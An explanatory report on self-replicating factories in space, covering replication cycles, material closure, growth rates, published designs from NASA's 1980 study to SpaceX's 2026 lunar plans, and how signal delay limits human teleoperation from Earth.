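# Controlling Self-Replicating Factories in Space: Human Operators or Autonomous AI

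## What is a self-replicating factory, and what has to be controlled?

A self-replicating factory uses local materials and energy to make the machines for another factory like itself. In engineers' proposals for space, rockets deliver a first set of machines, called the seed, to the Moon, Mercury, Mars or an asteroid. The seed digs up soil, refines it, makes parts and assembles them into more mining robots, furnaces and solar panels, until there is enough equipment for a second factory. Both factories then repeat the process. The appeal is mostly lower launch costs, because shipping a whole industry off Earth would be prohibitively expensive, while a seed might weigh about 100 tons.

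Nobody has built a self-replicating factory. In *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, Shubov (2021) writes that a fully self-replicating one may have to wait until people have already settled the solar system. He proposes a simpler kind that is operated by people and continues to import its most complicated parts.

The idea of machines that reproduce is much older than spaceflight. Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, trace it back to the late 1600s. They distinguish machines that only copy themselves, machines that evolve, and machines that make goods for people as well as copies of themselves. The space factory is of the third kind, whose designers mostly regard evolution as a danger to prevent through design.

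### From von Neumann's constructor to NASA's summer study

The mathematician John von Neumann, who took up the problem of machine reproduction in the 1940s, answered an old objection to it by using a machine's description of itself twice. The objection was that a machine needs this description to build a copy, but the description is part of the machine, so it must also contain a description of itself, and so on without end.

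Von Neumann's first model was informal. A machine with an arm sits in a "sea" of spare parts and reads instructions from a tape. It picks up a part, checks it against the tape, and either joins it to the growing copy or throws it back. When the body is complete, the machine copies the tape into it, this time without carrying out the instructions being copied. The final instruction then switches the copy on. Von Neumann later made the argument rigorous using an endless checkerboard in which each square takes one of 29 states. On it he designed a universal constructor, a machine that can build any machine from a given stock of parts if it has that machine's description. It can therefore build a copy of itself when given its own description.

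Von Neumann's self-replicating automaton included control from the start. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one of its modules, whose only function is to run two others in sequence. But this control task is very easy because the parts are ready-made and freely available.

Self-replication is a matter of degree, so the useful question about any design is what its surroundings have to supply. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) illustrates this with a row of finished industrial robots, each lacking one fuse. The first robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt, plugs it into its neighbour, and has in some sense reproduced. At the other extreme would be a machine that could copy itself out of a hot gas of mixed atoms. A lunar factory that starts with raw soil is far from the fuse-inserting robots. Freitas and Gilbreath estimate its replication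 program at roughly a trillion bits at most, about a hundred times their figure for the human genome.

Their volume is the report of a 1980 NASA summer study. Freitas and Merkle (2004) recount the study's origins in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, which is an insider's history because Freitas took part in the study. At a NASA workshop in 1979, a working group asked how long 100 tons of equipment on the Moon would need to make a million tons of solar cells. The equipment would need 6,000 years if it made only solar cells, but less than 20 if it first multiplied itself. The group added that a largely automated system might be enough, rather than a totally autonomous one. NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, liked the idea and pressed the summer study to examine it, and four participants left their assigned team to do so. The agency's next leadership chose not to fund their plan.

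### One replication cycle

The 1980 team sketched two lunar factories, one that builds separate copies of itself and one that grows outward from a central seed. The team designed both to run without people, partly because that was the harder engineering problem. The growing version starts as 100 tons of machinery, very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, and grows into a disk 120 metres across.

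Power comes from a canopy of solar cells three or four metres above the site. The design is rough enough that the team's power estimates for the seed range from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, with a nominal figure of 1.7. Paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight to make basalt slabs for the floor under the canopy. Mining robots dig a circular pit around the factory, haul the soil in and carry the waste back out as fill. In the chemical section, machines sort the soil into minerals and then extract the metals and other elements, largely with acid.

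The fabrication section casts basalt, iron or aluminium parts in moulds and finishes the complicated ones with lasers. Assembly robots take parts from a warehouse, fit them together and inspect the result. Mobile robots then carry the finished units to the edge of the site to extend the factory, or use them for repairs inside it. The warehouse's stock also lets the other sections keep working for a while when one stops.

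Inspecting a copy is difficult because it can look right, and even make useful goods, but still be unable to reproduce. The team therefore proposed a "fertility test" for an early laboratory demonstration, in which the copy has to build a copy of its own.

The last step is to start up the new factory, which means transferring command. In the design that builds separate factories, the parent's central computer directs the new site until it has copied its control functions there and handed over control. People can override those functions remotely at any time.

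### Closure

Engineers use "closure" to mean the share of the matter, energy and information needed for replication that the factory supplies itself. Matter closure means that the factory can make all its own parts, in sufficient number and fast enough. Energy closure means that it can generate enough power, in the right form, to build another factory. Information closure means that it can command every step. Even a fully closed factory takes in soil and sunlight from its surroundings.

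A self-replicating factory's parts list may never close. Making a gearbox requires a gear-cutting machine, whose own parts require further machines. According to Freitas and Gilbreath, the list stays finite if each part adds, on average, fewer than one new part, and otherwise grows forever. With an average of one half, a list of 1,000 parts grows by 500, then 250, then 125, and levels off at 2,000.

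For raw materials the team made numerical estimates. It worked out how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory must process per kilogram of new factory, element by element:

R = O / (E × I)

Here O is the element's share of the factory's mass, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction the refinery recovers, which the team set at 0.93. If a tenth of the factory is aluminium, R is about 1.6, because the soil of the Moon's dark plains is 6.8 percent aluminium. If one percent of the factory is carbon, R is about 103, because the soil contains only 104 parts per million of carbon. If the refinery extracts every element from the same stream of soil, the element with the highest R determines how much soil the factory has to dig.

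The team ran this calculation for three recipes. Its lunar factory, with 18 elements, reached complete materials closure at an R of 45. A factory with the 84 elements of American industry needed 2,984. Yet all three recipes passed 90 percent closure at values between 2 and 14, so the last few percent are by far the most expensive. The team concluded that it may be more economical to stop at 90 to 95 percent and import the rest. (The report also cites a range of 90 to 96 percent, but that comes from earlier studies of space manufacturing without replication.)

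These percentages count chemical elements and don't show whether the factory can turn them into working parts. Lunar soil is a fifth silicon, but Ellery points out in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016) that making microchips takes a foundry that costs billions, uses around 30 different physical and chemical processes and depends on a large inventory of reagents. To make its own chips, the factory would have to make the foundry too. Ellery considers this totally infeasible and looks for ways to build electronics from simpler components that a 3D printer might one day produce. The alternative is to ship the chips from Earth. They weigh very little, so a factory can make nearly all of its own mass and still be unable to run without deliveries. Researchers call such imported parts "vitamins".

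Engineers have so far demonstrated only parts of the cycle. The RepRap, a 3D printer that Ellery takes as his starting point, prints its own plastic parts but not its metal rods, motors, electronics or sensors. *From Early Concepts to Lunar Hypertelescopes* (2026) reports that several groups have made construction elements out of simulated lunar soil. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) predicts that robots will set up imported reactors and process equipment well before they can manufacture the active components of such equipment. That order seems right, because installing a machine is much easier than making one.

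### Growth

If a factory doubles every *t* years, then after *T* years there are

N = 2^(T/t)

factories' worth of equipment. The doubling time *t* need not be the time to produce an exact replica. For Shubov it is the time in which the factory doubles its mass, its energy production and its output of machines.

The table is for a 100-ton seed factory that doubles its mass every year. It also shows how much the factory would import each year if it made 96 percent of its new mass itself and brought the other 4 percent from Earth.

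| Years of growth | Factories | Total mass (tons) | Imports in that year (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 200 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 3,200 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 102,400 | 2,048 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3,276,800 | 65,536 |

Imports double along with everything else. A 4 percent gap that hardly matters for the first copy requires, by the tenth year, a shipment twenty times as heavy as the original seed. At 80 percent closure, which *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) mentions, the tenth year's shipment would be 10,240 tons. This is why *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016), which describes near-complete closure as vastly easier than complete closure, still sets complete closure as the eventual goal. It proposes starting with a small, primitive set of machines and having each generation build a more advanced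 one.

The NASA team assumed yearly doubling as a "strawman" figure, and it is a generous one. The team's table reaches 1,024 factories only in working year 11, because setup takes the first year. The table allows two calendar years for every working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle through the lunar night, so reaching 1,024 factories takes 22 calendar years. The report also gives the formula for yearly output as 100 log₂ N tons, but the numbers in its table fit 100N.

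Small changes in the doubling time have large effects. If the factory takes two years to double instead of one, ten years yield 32 factories instead of 1,024. The doubling time depends on details such as printer speed. In one benchmark in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, a first set of production equipment makes 24.5 tons a year if its printers deposit half a kilogram an hour, but only 4.9 tons if they deposit a tenth of a kilogram. Crowding also slows growth. A factory surrounded by its own copies has no room to build, and unless materials can still pass through the surrounding factories, growth drops from exponential to quadratic.

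### The control jobs

The NASA report assigns nearly everything to a central computer, which would coordinate production, scheduling, repairs, inspections and maintenance and respond instantly to emergencies. These are different problems, so it helps to consider them separately.

- Design: working out what to build, and changing the plan when the soil differs from the survey or someone invents a better machine.
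- Scheduling: deciding which machine does what and when, so that the furnaces do not wait for ore or the assembly robots for bearings.
- Moving machines: driving haulers, positioning arms, keeping a laser on its line.
- Diagnosing faults: telling a worn bearing from a bad sensor, or a bad batch of metal from a bad mould.
- Repair: getting to the broken machine, taking it apart and putting it back in order.
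- Deciding whether to replicate at all.

The last of these requires decisions that are easy to overlook, because the word "self-replicating" suggests they have already been made. The team listed questions that somebody has to answer for any such system, including how large a factory should grow, how many copies it should make, where they should go and when they should shut down. In one of the team's layouts, each factory builds three copies and then switches to making goods, and growth ends after three generations with 40 factories (1 + 3 + 9 + 27).

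The jobs also have very different timescales. An arm that slips needs correction within a fraction of a second, a schedule can go unchanged for hours, and the decision to replicate comes up about once a year if the factory doubles yearly.

### Three modes of control

In teleoperation, a person directs each of a machine's movements from a distance. In supervisory control, a person sets goals and handles exceptions while the machine carries out the steps. In full autonomy, the machines plan, act and recover from faults without human involvement.

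Although the NASA team designed for full autonomy, it conceded that a lunar factory could work in the other modes too. The computer on the Moon might only relay commands from workers on Earth, or it might handle routine operations under human supervision. People might also live in the factory and help it reproduce. The factory would still multiply in all of these cases, but its information closure would change, because commands from Earth are another import, although they don't have to be carried by rocket.

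Whether the factory uses AI is separate from whether it runs without people. Fixed automation repeats a programmed sequence, perhaps with a few sensor checks. Von Neumann's machine in its sea of parts and a machine that stamps out nuts are both examples. The nut machine may run unattended for days, as long as the metal arrives in the expected shape and place. AI here means software that interprets its surroundings and chooses actions in situations its programmers did not spell out. A hauler that uses AI to steer around boulders can still be working under a supervisor who chose the destination.

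Designers have some choice in how much AI a job requires. Ellery notes that automated factories on Earth work partly because their builders control the environment, which reduces surprises. The same approach should work in a casting hall on the Moon, but much less well in the mining pit.

One factory can therefore mix all of these. The nut machine runs a fixed program. Haulers drive themselves while an operator on Earth watches for exceptions. When a conveyor jams in a way nobody foresaw, the operator takes control of a robot arm to clear it. Engineers on Earth send up revised designs. Even if software later took over all those tasks, people could still be the ones who decide whether to build the next factory.

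## Who runs the factory in the designs proposed so far?

Designers of space factories disagree widely about who should run them. The NASA team of 1980 wanted nobody on the site. In *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2013), Metzger and colleagues have people on Earth steer the machines until the machines can operate on their own. Shubov would run a lunar factory from Earth but send astronauts to run one anywhere else. Jensen's *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) has robots work alone on an asteroid for 12 years. SpaceX announced in 2026 that it will build factories on the Moon with the help of robots, but it has not explained who or what will direct them.

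| Design | Seed | Doubling time | Imports after the seed | Location | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA team, 1980 | 100 tons | 1 year (assumed) | None, or the last 5 to 10 percent | Moon | Computer on site, reprogrammable from Earth |
| Metzger and colleagues, 2013 | 7.7 tons at first, 12 to 41 tons in all | About 2 to 5 years (implied) | Electronics, later nothing | Moon, then asteroid belt | People on Earth, later the machines |
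| Shubov, 2021 | No figure (700 to 3,000 tons implied) | No estimate; hopes for under 1 year | The most complicated machinery | Moon, Mercury, Mars, asteroid belt | People on Earth for the Moon, astronauts elsewhere |
| Jensen, 2023 | One rocket payload | At most 15 months for the robots (implied) | None; all processors come with the seed | Asteroid | Robots and a base station |
| SpaceX, 2026 | No figure | No figure | Chips and some other parts | Moon | Robots, with their control unspecified |

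The entries marked "implied" are arithmetic on the designers' own growth figures.

### NASA's factory without a crew

The NASA team argued for replication because sending construction workers to the Moon is expensive and dangerous. Freitas and Gilbreath want the factory automated as far as possible for the same reason. But even an automated factory eventually uses up the minerals around it, falls into disrepair, or no longer makes what people on Earth want. People would then have to go and rebuild it, bringing back the expense that automation was meant to avoid, unless the factory could build its own successor.

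The team called its factory remotely controlled, and also claimed that it could expand unaided. Both descriptions can be true because machines on the Moon would do the mining, manufacturing and construction, while people on Earth would keep the design work. Those people could change what the factory makes, and could improve, enlarge or reorganise the next factory before the machines built it, so a "copy" need not be exact.

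The team planned to start with teleoperation and automate more of the work in steps. One advantage of this order is that engineers can use a record of the operators' interventions to see what goes wrong and decide which tasks are ready for software.

The team also conceded that keeping a few people on site for unforeseen faults might be economical. This seems right, because the rarest faults are the least worthwhile to automate. Each takes engineering effort to anticipate and saves very little work, so at some point a mechanic is cheaper. On the Moon, though, an operator on Earth can handle many surprises through a robot's arms, without needing air or transport home. The case for a person on site is strongest for faults that the robots' hands can't fix or that cut the radio link.

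### From remote control to autonomy

Metzger and colleagues built their design around this gradual handover. Their first set of equipment weighs about 7.7 tons and includes excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, 3D printers and three humanoid robots for assembly. It cannot make a full copy of itself, so rockets keep bringing the parts it lacks. The cheapest case requires landing a total of 12 tons over about 20 years, and a faster case requires 41 tons. Summaries of the paper give different seed masses, and any of these three figures could arguably be called the seed mass.

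The cheap case ends with 156 tons of equipment on the Moon, including 60 humanoid robots. The fast case ends with as much as 40,000 tons and 100,000 robots. If both take two decades, the equipment doubles roughly every five years in the cheap case and every two years in the fast one. Both cases grow more slowly than the NASA team's design, which doubles every year, and both start with much less equipment.

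Under the plan, the factory depends less on Earth for both parts and control over successive generations of machines. The first machines arrive complete, and people on Earth or at a lunar outpost operate them. The next generation is cruder, because the factory makes the structural parts itself and imports only boxes of electronics. By the third generation, the factory makes circuit boards and imports the chips, while engineers experiment with autonomy. People then move from close to loose supervision, and the factory starts making its own chips at about the time it needs very little supervision.

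These two kinds of independence can be achieved separately. A factory could run itself using imported chips, or make all its own parts while people on Earth operate it. Metzger and colleagues want both because they intend to send the industry on to the asteroid belt, where teleoperation from Earth is unworkable and deliveries are slow. They would develop the machines first on the Moon, which is close enough for people to intervene.

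The paper's growth model covers masses, manufacturing rates and imports. It does not show that the robots will become capable enough on schedule. The paper supports that claim separately, with a scale of robot intelligence. If autonomy came late, the lunar factory could still grow with enough operators, though 100,000 robots would need a great many, and the move to the asteroid belt would have to wait for autonomy.

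### Shubov's guided factory

The NASA team treated people on site at its lunar factory as a burden. Shubov wants to settle the solar system, so people are part of his factory's purpose, and its crew would begin a settlement. The astronauts who run the factory are also among the first to use its products, which include steel building blocks for their living quarters. Later they grow food there.

Shubov's factory has a power station, a system that turns ore into materials, a system that shapes the materials and assembles machines, and a transport system. Mining robots gather the ore. Robots also do most of the assembly, and astronauts guide parts of it. On Mercury, on Mars and in the asteroid belt, the astronauts arrive with the equipment, and Shubov expects the set-up there to take about ten years. He considers this set-up the riskiest and most expensive part of colonising the inner solar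 system.

For the Moon, however, he expects people to operate the factory from Earth, where "tens of thousands of computers" would monitor and control the shaping and assembly system. He does not say why he treats the Moon differently, but it is close, and remote control works better over short distances.

The colony imports much more than chips. Every part of the first power station comes from Earth, and turbines would too. Shubov suspects that solar cells may be too complicated for a lunar base to make, since they need semiconductor layers less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A lunar factory could instead make glass covers for imported cells. He also says that total shipments from Earth may rise once exponential growth starts, even though the colony will make a growing share of its own machinery.

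Shubov defines the seed mass as the smallest factory that can make everything needed for growth, but he never estimates it. His later figures allow a rough guess. After 10 to 12 doublings, the colony contains several million tons of structure and machinery. If "several" means three, it began with roughly 700 to 3,000 tons, which is 7 to 30 times the mass of NASA's seed, though much of that may be housing.

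Shubov doesn't give a doubling time for the whole factory either, but he estimates how fast its metalworking machines could work. He uses "own mass production time", the time a machine takes to make its own mass in product. A 25-ton machine that makes thin steel pipe needs two days, and nut-making machines need 10 to 26 days. A typical piece of metal would go through about five machines and then robotic assemblers, and Shubov allows 12 to 20 days for all of these together. At that rate the metalworking line would produce 18 to 30 times its own mass in a year, so it could be a small part of a factory that doubles yearly.

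These rates come partly from sellers' listings for industrial machines on Earth, and Shubov assumes the machines work 20 hours a day. On Earth, workers load such machines, replace worn tools and clear jams. A lunar factory can reach the same rates only if people or automated systems do this work there, which the speed estimate implicitly assumes.

### Is full autonomy beyond current technology?

Shubov concludes that a "fully robotic and independent" factory is beyond current capabilities, and may remain so until people have settled the solar system. He argues that nobody knows how long the known difficulties will take to overcome, and that there may be others nobody has thought of. He compares the idea with Cyrano de Bergerac's multi-stage Moon rocket of 1655 and the solar-powered, fully mechanised economy that John Etzler described in the 1830s. Both ideas later proved technically feasible,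 but they were proposed long before anyone could carry them out.

The historical comparison is better evidence for uncertainty than for a long wait. Cyrano's rocket took about three centuries, but plenty of other inventions took a decade, and we can't tell from the comparison which kind this is.

Calling a factory "robotic" is also a separate claim from calling it "independent," and Shubov's evidence mostly concerns independence. The turbines and solar cells are good reasons to doubt that an early factory could do without deliveries, but they are irrelevant to whether a person must direct the machines that install them.

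He says surprisingly little about the robotic part for a paper with so much engineering data. He compares types of heat engine for the power station, cites a database of 83 designs for nuclear power in space, and tabulates 18 tests or designs of electric thrusters. He does not cover control in similar detail, and gives no estimate of how often machines would jam, which repairs the robots of 2021 could manage, or how many decisions per hour would need a person.

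His own lunar factory makes the claim harder to defend. If people on Earth can run it with nobody on the Moon, then robots can do the physical work and the factory lacks only judgement. It isn't clear how much of that judgement would come from people. Tens of thousands of computers might mean tens of thousands of operators, an enormous staff for a young factory. If software did most of the work and people watched, the factory would already be well on the way to autonomy, even with its computers on Earth.

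Shubov may still be right. Robots have difficulty repairing unfamiliar damage with whatever materials are on hand, and a designer who wants to start with known technology has good reason to include people. But Shubov does not say what new capability would change his conclusion, so a reader in 2026 cannot tell from his paper whether five years of progress in robotics have made a difference.

People would in any case do a huge amount of the work before launch. Shubov thinks designing the shaping and assembly system alone may take hundreds of thousands of expert-years. Elsewhere he estimates tens of thousands for the whole path from ore to finished product. The two estimates contradict each other, but on either one, the most labour-intensive control job is the design work done on Earth.

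### What kind of controller could a factory make?

Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, starts with the hardware. Nearly every machine in a factory needs motors to move it and electronics to control the motors. If a 3D printer could make both from lunar materials, it would be close to being able to make another printer and much of the factory around it.

Ellery regards a lunar chip foundry as infeasible, so he proposes vacuum tubes, which computers used before transistors. A factory could make them from metals, glass and ceramics. Because the tubes are bulky, a general-purpose computer built from them would be enormous, so he would wire them into small neural networks, circuits that store the control rules in the strengths of their connections. His group has printed parts of electric motors, using materials such as plastic filled with iron powder, but a motor made entirely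 from lunar minerals, with printed electronics to run it, is still a proposal.

If Ellery's approach works, the factory will not need chips from Earth. Its vacuum-tube controllers could run a motor or keep a rover on its path, but they could not run the kind of software that might diagnose an unfamiliar fault. Imported chips could run that software, so for a long time the factories best able to work without operators will probably be the ones that depend on Earth for their chips.

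Jensen accepts that dependence and tries to get by with few chips. One rocket delivers a base station, four robots that he calls spiders, and modest supplies to an asteroid. Only the base station and the spiders have modern processors, which come from Earth. The spiders use the asteroid's material to build more spiders and a much larger number of simple helpers, which repeat mechanical programs and are at the level of 18th- or 19th-century technology. In his simulation, the four spiders become 3,000, with more than 23,500 other pieces of equipment, and turn the asteroid into a rotating space station almost five kilometres across in 12 years.

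This division of labour is attractive because there are about eight simple machines for every spider, and a machine that only grinds rock can work without any understanding of its wider surroundings. But the spiders then have to deal with everything the helpers can't, including broken helpers. Jensen's simulation can show that the quantities of rock, equipment and time are consistent, but not that a spider would recognise and clear a blockage that nobody had programmed into the simulation. The spiders would need that ability to keep the factory running for 12 years without people.

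### SpaceX's robots on the Moon

SpaceX has far more money than any of these designers had but has published far less engineering. Musk described its plan for lunar factories on 4 August 2026, during the company's first earnings call since going public. Gerut (2026), in *‘Pure insanity’*, quotes him as promising to land "a lot of tonnage" on the Moon and build factories there, with robots that "will be helpful with that". The factories would make satellites that carry AI computers. An electromagnetic launcher, which SpaceX calls a mass driver, would throw the satellites into space without rockets.

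SpaceX had already described the scheme in the filings for its share sale. According to The Next Web's *‘I know this sounds totally nuts’*, the satellite factories would mine lunar soil for aluminium, titanium and silicon, while chips and other light parts would come from Earth. Meyerson (2026), in *Commercial Space Is Humming Along. Let’s Get Ready For Hyperdrive*, adds that SpaceX intends to produce solar power systems, fuel and water from lunar materials. Meyerson has a commercial interest in the plan because he co-founded Interlune, which hopes to mine helium-3 on the Moon.

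In *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, Kovac reports that Musk told investors it would all happen "faster than you think", and notes his record of missed timelines. However, according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026), the company warned investors that its lunar and orbital ambitions rely on unproven technologies and may never be profitable. The law requires such warnings, and they also protect the company from lawsuits, so they are weak evidence that SpaceX privately doubts the plan, though they do confirm that it has not demonstrated the technology.

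SpaceX has left almost entirely open whether people or software would run its planned Moon factories. It has given no detailed plans for the robotic workforce, according to The Indian Express' *SpaceX plans to build factories on the Moon, says Elon Musk*. Jim Cantrell, who worked at SpaceX in its early days, told Gerut that the workers will probably be Optimus robots, the humanoids made by Musk's car company Tesla, but either software or a person on Earth could control those. SpaceX also hasn't explained who would repair the robots or decide what to do when a furnace fails.

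A radio signal reaches the Moon in about 1.3 seconds, so distance does not rule out having human operators on Earth steer robots there. Cantrell also told Gerut, incorrectly, that a text message takes about ten minutes to reach the Moon, which would make such steering impossible.

Others in the industry also assume there will be no human workers. Jaret Matthews, whose company Astrolab builds lunar rovers, told Gerut that nobody planning industry on the Moon imagines "a workforce of humans wrenching on things there", because it would be too expensive and dangerous. The NASA team gave the same reasons in 1980. Matthews's description of the Moon suggests that the robots will need more maintenance than Cantrell expects, which is little besides electricity and some lubrication in their joints. Lunar dust is abrasive and electrically charged, it clings to solar panels, and one piece of equipment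 can be far below freezing on one side and above boiling on the other.

Automating a lunar factory from the start would also conflict somewhat with SpaceX's own engineering method. The company's *S-1/A*, its amended prospectus, describes five steps, with automation last and only for processes that already work. A lunar factory has no proven processes yet. SpaceX could follow its method by testing each process on Earth first, or by having people steer the robots on the Moon until the process is proven, as Metzger and colleagues propose.

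The news since August has been more about transport and infrastructure than factories. *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in November 2026 NASA named SpaceX among eight companies that may compete for up to $10 billion in contracts to deliver equipment to the Moon over the next decade. NASA also chose SpaceX to launch satellites in 2028 that will test communications between astronauts and mission controllers, and it plans to build up power, cargo transport and communications on the Moon between 2029 and 2032. None of the contracts is for a factory, though a factory run from Earth would need all of these services.

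### Robot-staffed is not the same as self-replicating

A factory staffed by robots may be unable to reproduce. Suppose that rockets deliver 100 tons of machinery to start a satellite plant and another 100 tons every year. After ten years, the plant has 1,100 tons of equipment if nothing has worn out. A self-replicating factory that starts with 100 tons and doubles every year has 102,400 tons. If deliveries stopped, the satellite plant would stop growing and slowly wear out, even if robots did all the work. By contrast, Shubov's factory on Mercury multiplies its equipment with thousands of people running it.

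The lunar factories in SpaceX's filings make satellites, and the published descriptions don't commit the company to building factories that make more factories. Some of the products could be used for both, such as solar panels, which can power a smelter as well as a satellite. The Indian Express quotes Musk as wanting robots on the Moon "to scale up manufacturing". He may have meant that robots would make more machinery from lunar materials, or that they would unpack and install equipment brought by rocket. His emphasis on landing tonnage suggests that rockets would bring a lot of equipment.

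Musk has made an explicit claim about replication, though on social media. In February 2026 he called Optimus the first "Von Neumann machine", one that could build a civilisation by itself on any viable planet (Finviz, 2026). In August he said more specifically that about a million Optimus robots and a gigawatt of solar power would form a system "capable of replicating itself entirely from local materials" (Benzinga, *Elon Musk Says 1 Million Optimus Robots, 1 GW of Solar Could*, 2026).

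This seed would be very heavy. If each robot weighed 60 kilograms, a million of them would weigh 60,000 tons. A gigawatt of the commercial solar panels that Shubov considers would add about 16,000 tons, and the mines, furnaces and workshops would add more. Relative to mass, the power would be comparable to that of NASA's seed factory, at about 13 kilowatts per ton of robots and panels against NASA's 17.

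"Entirely" is the difficult part, because every Optimus needs chips, and in SpaceX's filings even the satellites' chips come from Earth. A million robots could be excellent miners, welders and mechanics and still be unable to make the processors for more robots.

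## How far from Earth does remote operation work?

People on Earth can steer robots on the Moon directly, though slowly. On Mercury, on Mars or on Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid belt, they can only send instructions that the robots then carry out alone. The reason is the round-trip delay, the time between sending a command and seeing its result. Radio signals travel at the speed of light, *c*, which is about 300,000 kilometres per second. For a factory at distance *d*, the minimum is

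round-trip delay = 2d / c

The Moon is 384,400 kilometres away on average, so a radio signal takes 2.6 seconds to get there and back. The planets' distances from Earth change as they and Earth circle the Sun, so a reply from Mars can take seven times as long at some times as at others.

| Destination | Distance from Earth (million km) | Round-trip delay | Waiting time for 100 corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
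| Moon | 0.36 to 0.41 | 2.4 to 2.7 seconds | About 4 minutes |
| Mercury | 77 to 222 | 9 to 25 minutes | 14 to 41 hours |
| Mars | 55 to 401 | 6 to 45 minutes | 10 to 74 hours |
| Ceres | 240 to 595 | 27 to 66 minutes | 44 to 110 hours |

The last column is for an assembly job in which an operator corrects the robot's movements 100 times and waits one round trip after each correction.

Few plausible factory sites have delays between 3 seconds and 6 minutes. The exceptions are asteroids that pass close to Earth. An asteroid 10 million kilometres away has a delay of about 67 seconds, but it will usually be much further away within months.

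### Relays, blackouts and data rates

Real delays are longer than the formula gives. *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) puts the Earth–Moon round trip at five to six seconds when the signal goes through a relay satellite in synchronous orbit. The satellite is about 36,000 kilometres up, so the detour adds only about a quarter of a second. Most of the extra time presumably came from equipment that processed and relayed the signal. Newer equipment still adds delay. When astronauts on the International Space Station control robots on the ground, the round trip can take 0.8 seconds, although light could cover the 400 kilometres and back in three milliseconds.

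Contact can also fail altogether. A factory on the Moon's near side always has Earth in its sky, so a few ground stations spaced around Earth can stay in touch with it. A factory on the far side needs a relay satellite. A factory on Mars faces away from Earth for about half of each day. Every 26 months, Mars also passes behind the Sun, which disrupts radio, and NASA stops sending commands for about two weeks. Mercury passes behind the Sun about every four months.

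A factory on Mars could stop growing during these two weeks with little effect on its overall growth, because they are less than 2 percent of its time. But it would have to stop safely, since metal solidifies in a furnace that loses power, and the power system needs attention too. Machines on Mars therefore have to be able to keep the factory safe without human direction for two weeks, even if people on Earth direct them the rest of the time.

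Distance also reduces how much data the factory can send. With the same transmitter and antennas, a signal from Mars at its average distance of 225 million kilometres is about 340,000 times weaker than one from the Moon. NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars can send roughly 3,000 bits per second directly to Earth at best, but up to 2 million bits per second to relay satellites orbiting Mars. A one-megabyte photograph of a jammed conveyor would take about 45 minutes to send over the direct link and four seconds to send to a satellite.

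The chapter *Technology Assessment of Advanced Automation for Space Missions* in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* proposes saving data by equipping a spacecraft with a model of its expected observations, which it uses to reduce what it observes to the information people need. A factory could do the same and report mainly deviations from its plan. The drawback is that on-site software then selects what the operators on Earth see.

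### Move and wait

Ferrell (1964), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, studied how people controlling a robot arm cope with a delay. The arm could only move in two directions and grip. In one experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), operators had to grasp a small block with a delay of 0, 1, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds.

The operators stopped trying to move the arm continuously. They made a short movement without feedback, waited to see where the arm had gone, and then made the next one. In further experiments, Ferrell and his co-workers found that even a 0.3-second delay is too long for people to coordinate a continuous movement.

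Operators used this "move and wait" strategy so consistently that Ferrell could predict how long a task would take. Leaving out a small allowance for reaction time, the total is roughly

T = W + N × D

Here W is the working time without a delay, N is the number of corrections, and D is the round-trip delay. More precise tasks need more corrections, but the number rises slowly. Ferrell found that it increases with the logarithm of the distance moved divided by the permitted error, so each tenfold reduction in the permitted error adds the same number of corrections.

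Black tested whether this holds for a more capable arm that could move and turn in every direction, like a human arm. To delay the operator's picture by 3.5 seconds, he ran a video tape at 7.5 inches per second through two recorders 26.25 inches apart. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and fitted a plate with a hole over a peg. Each task had an easy and a difficult version, and each student did each version ten times with the delay and ten times without it, for a total of 360 trials.

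All the students adopted move and wait without being told about it. Tasks took about ten times as long with the delay, and the time again rose in a straight line with the number of waits. Each wait added slightly more than the 3.5 seconds of the delay. The delay slowed final positioning most, while carrying an object across the table took up a smaller share of the total time than before.

The experiment tested only three students working with wooden blocks, and the flat television picture made depth hard to judge even without a delay. Black points out that the factor of ten is specific to these tasks and this delay. The straight-line relationship is more useful for planning a factory because both Black and Ferrell found it, using very different arms.

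### What the delay costs a factory

Suppose that fitting a bearing takes ten minutes of arm movement and 100 corrections. With an operator on Earth, the job takes about 14 minutes on the Moon. On Mars, with a round-trip delay of 20 minutes, it takes about 33.5 hours, nearly all of it waiting.

If the arm worked around the clock for a year, it could fit about 37,000 bearings on the Moon but only about 260 on Mars. The operator could direct other arms during the waits, but the Martian arm would still be idle for 99.5 percent of the year, and hiring more operators would not speed it up. The factory on Mars could match the lunar rate by installing 140 times as many arms, but it would then have to build that many for its copy too, which would lengthen its doubling time.

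The arm spends half its time idle when the delay equals the working time per correction, which is six seconds in this example. A six-second delay corresponds to 900,000 kilometres, a little over twice the distance to the Moon. The limit is much closer for delicate work. Black's students needed so many corrections that they spent most of their time waiting when the delay was 3.5 seconds, so a lunar arm doing similar work would be idle most of the time.

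### Ways to cope with the delay

A predictor display immediately shows the operator the likely result of a movement. *Review of Teleoperator Research* (Sheridan, 1984) describes one in which the operator's commands go both to the distant arm and to a computer model of it. The computer draws the model over the delayed video, where the real arm will appear one round trip later. The operator can therefore make a longer movement before stopping to check.

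Sheridan writes that the display reduced completion times by "50-150 percent" at delays of one to three seconds. A completion time can't fall by more than 100 percent, so he may have meant that tasks took 50 to 150 percent longer without the display. That would be a reduction of about 33 to 60 percent.

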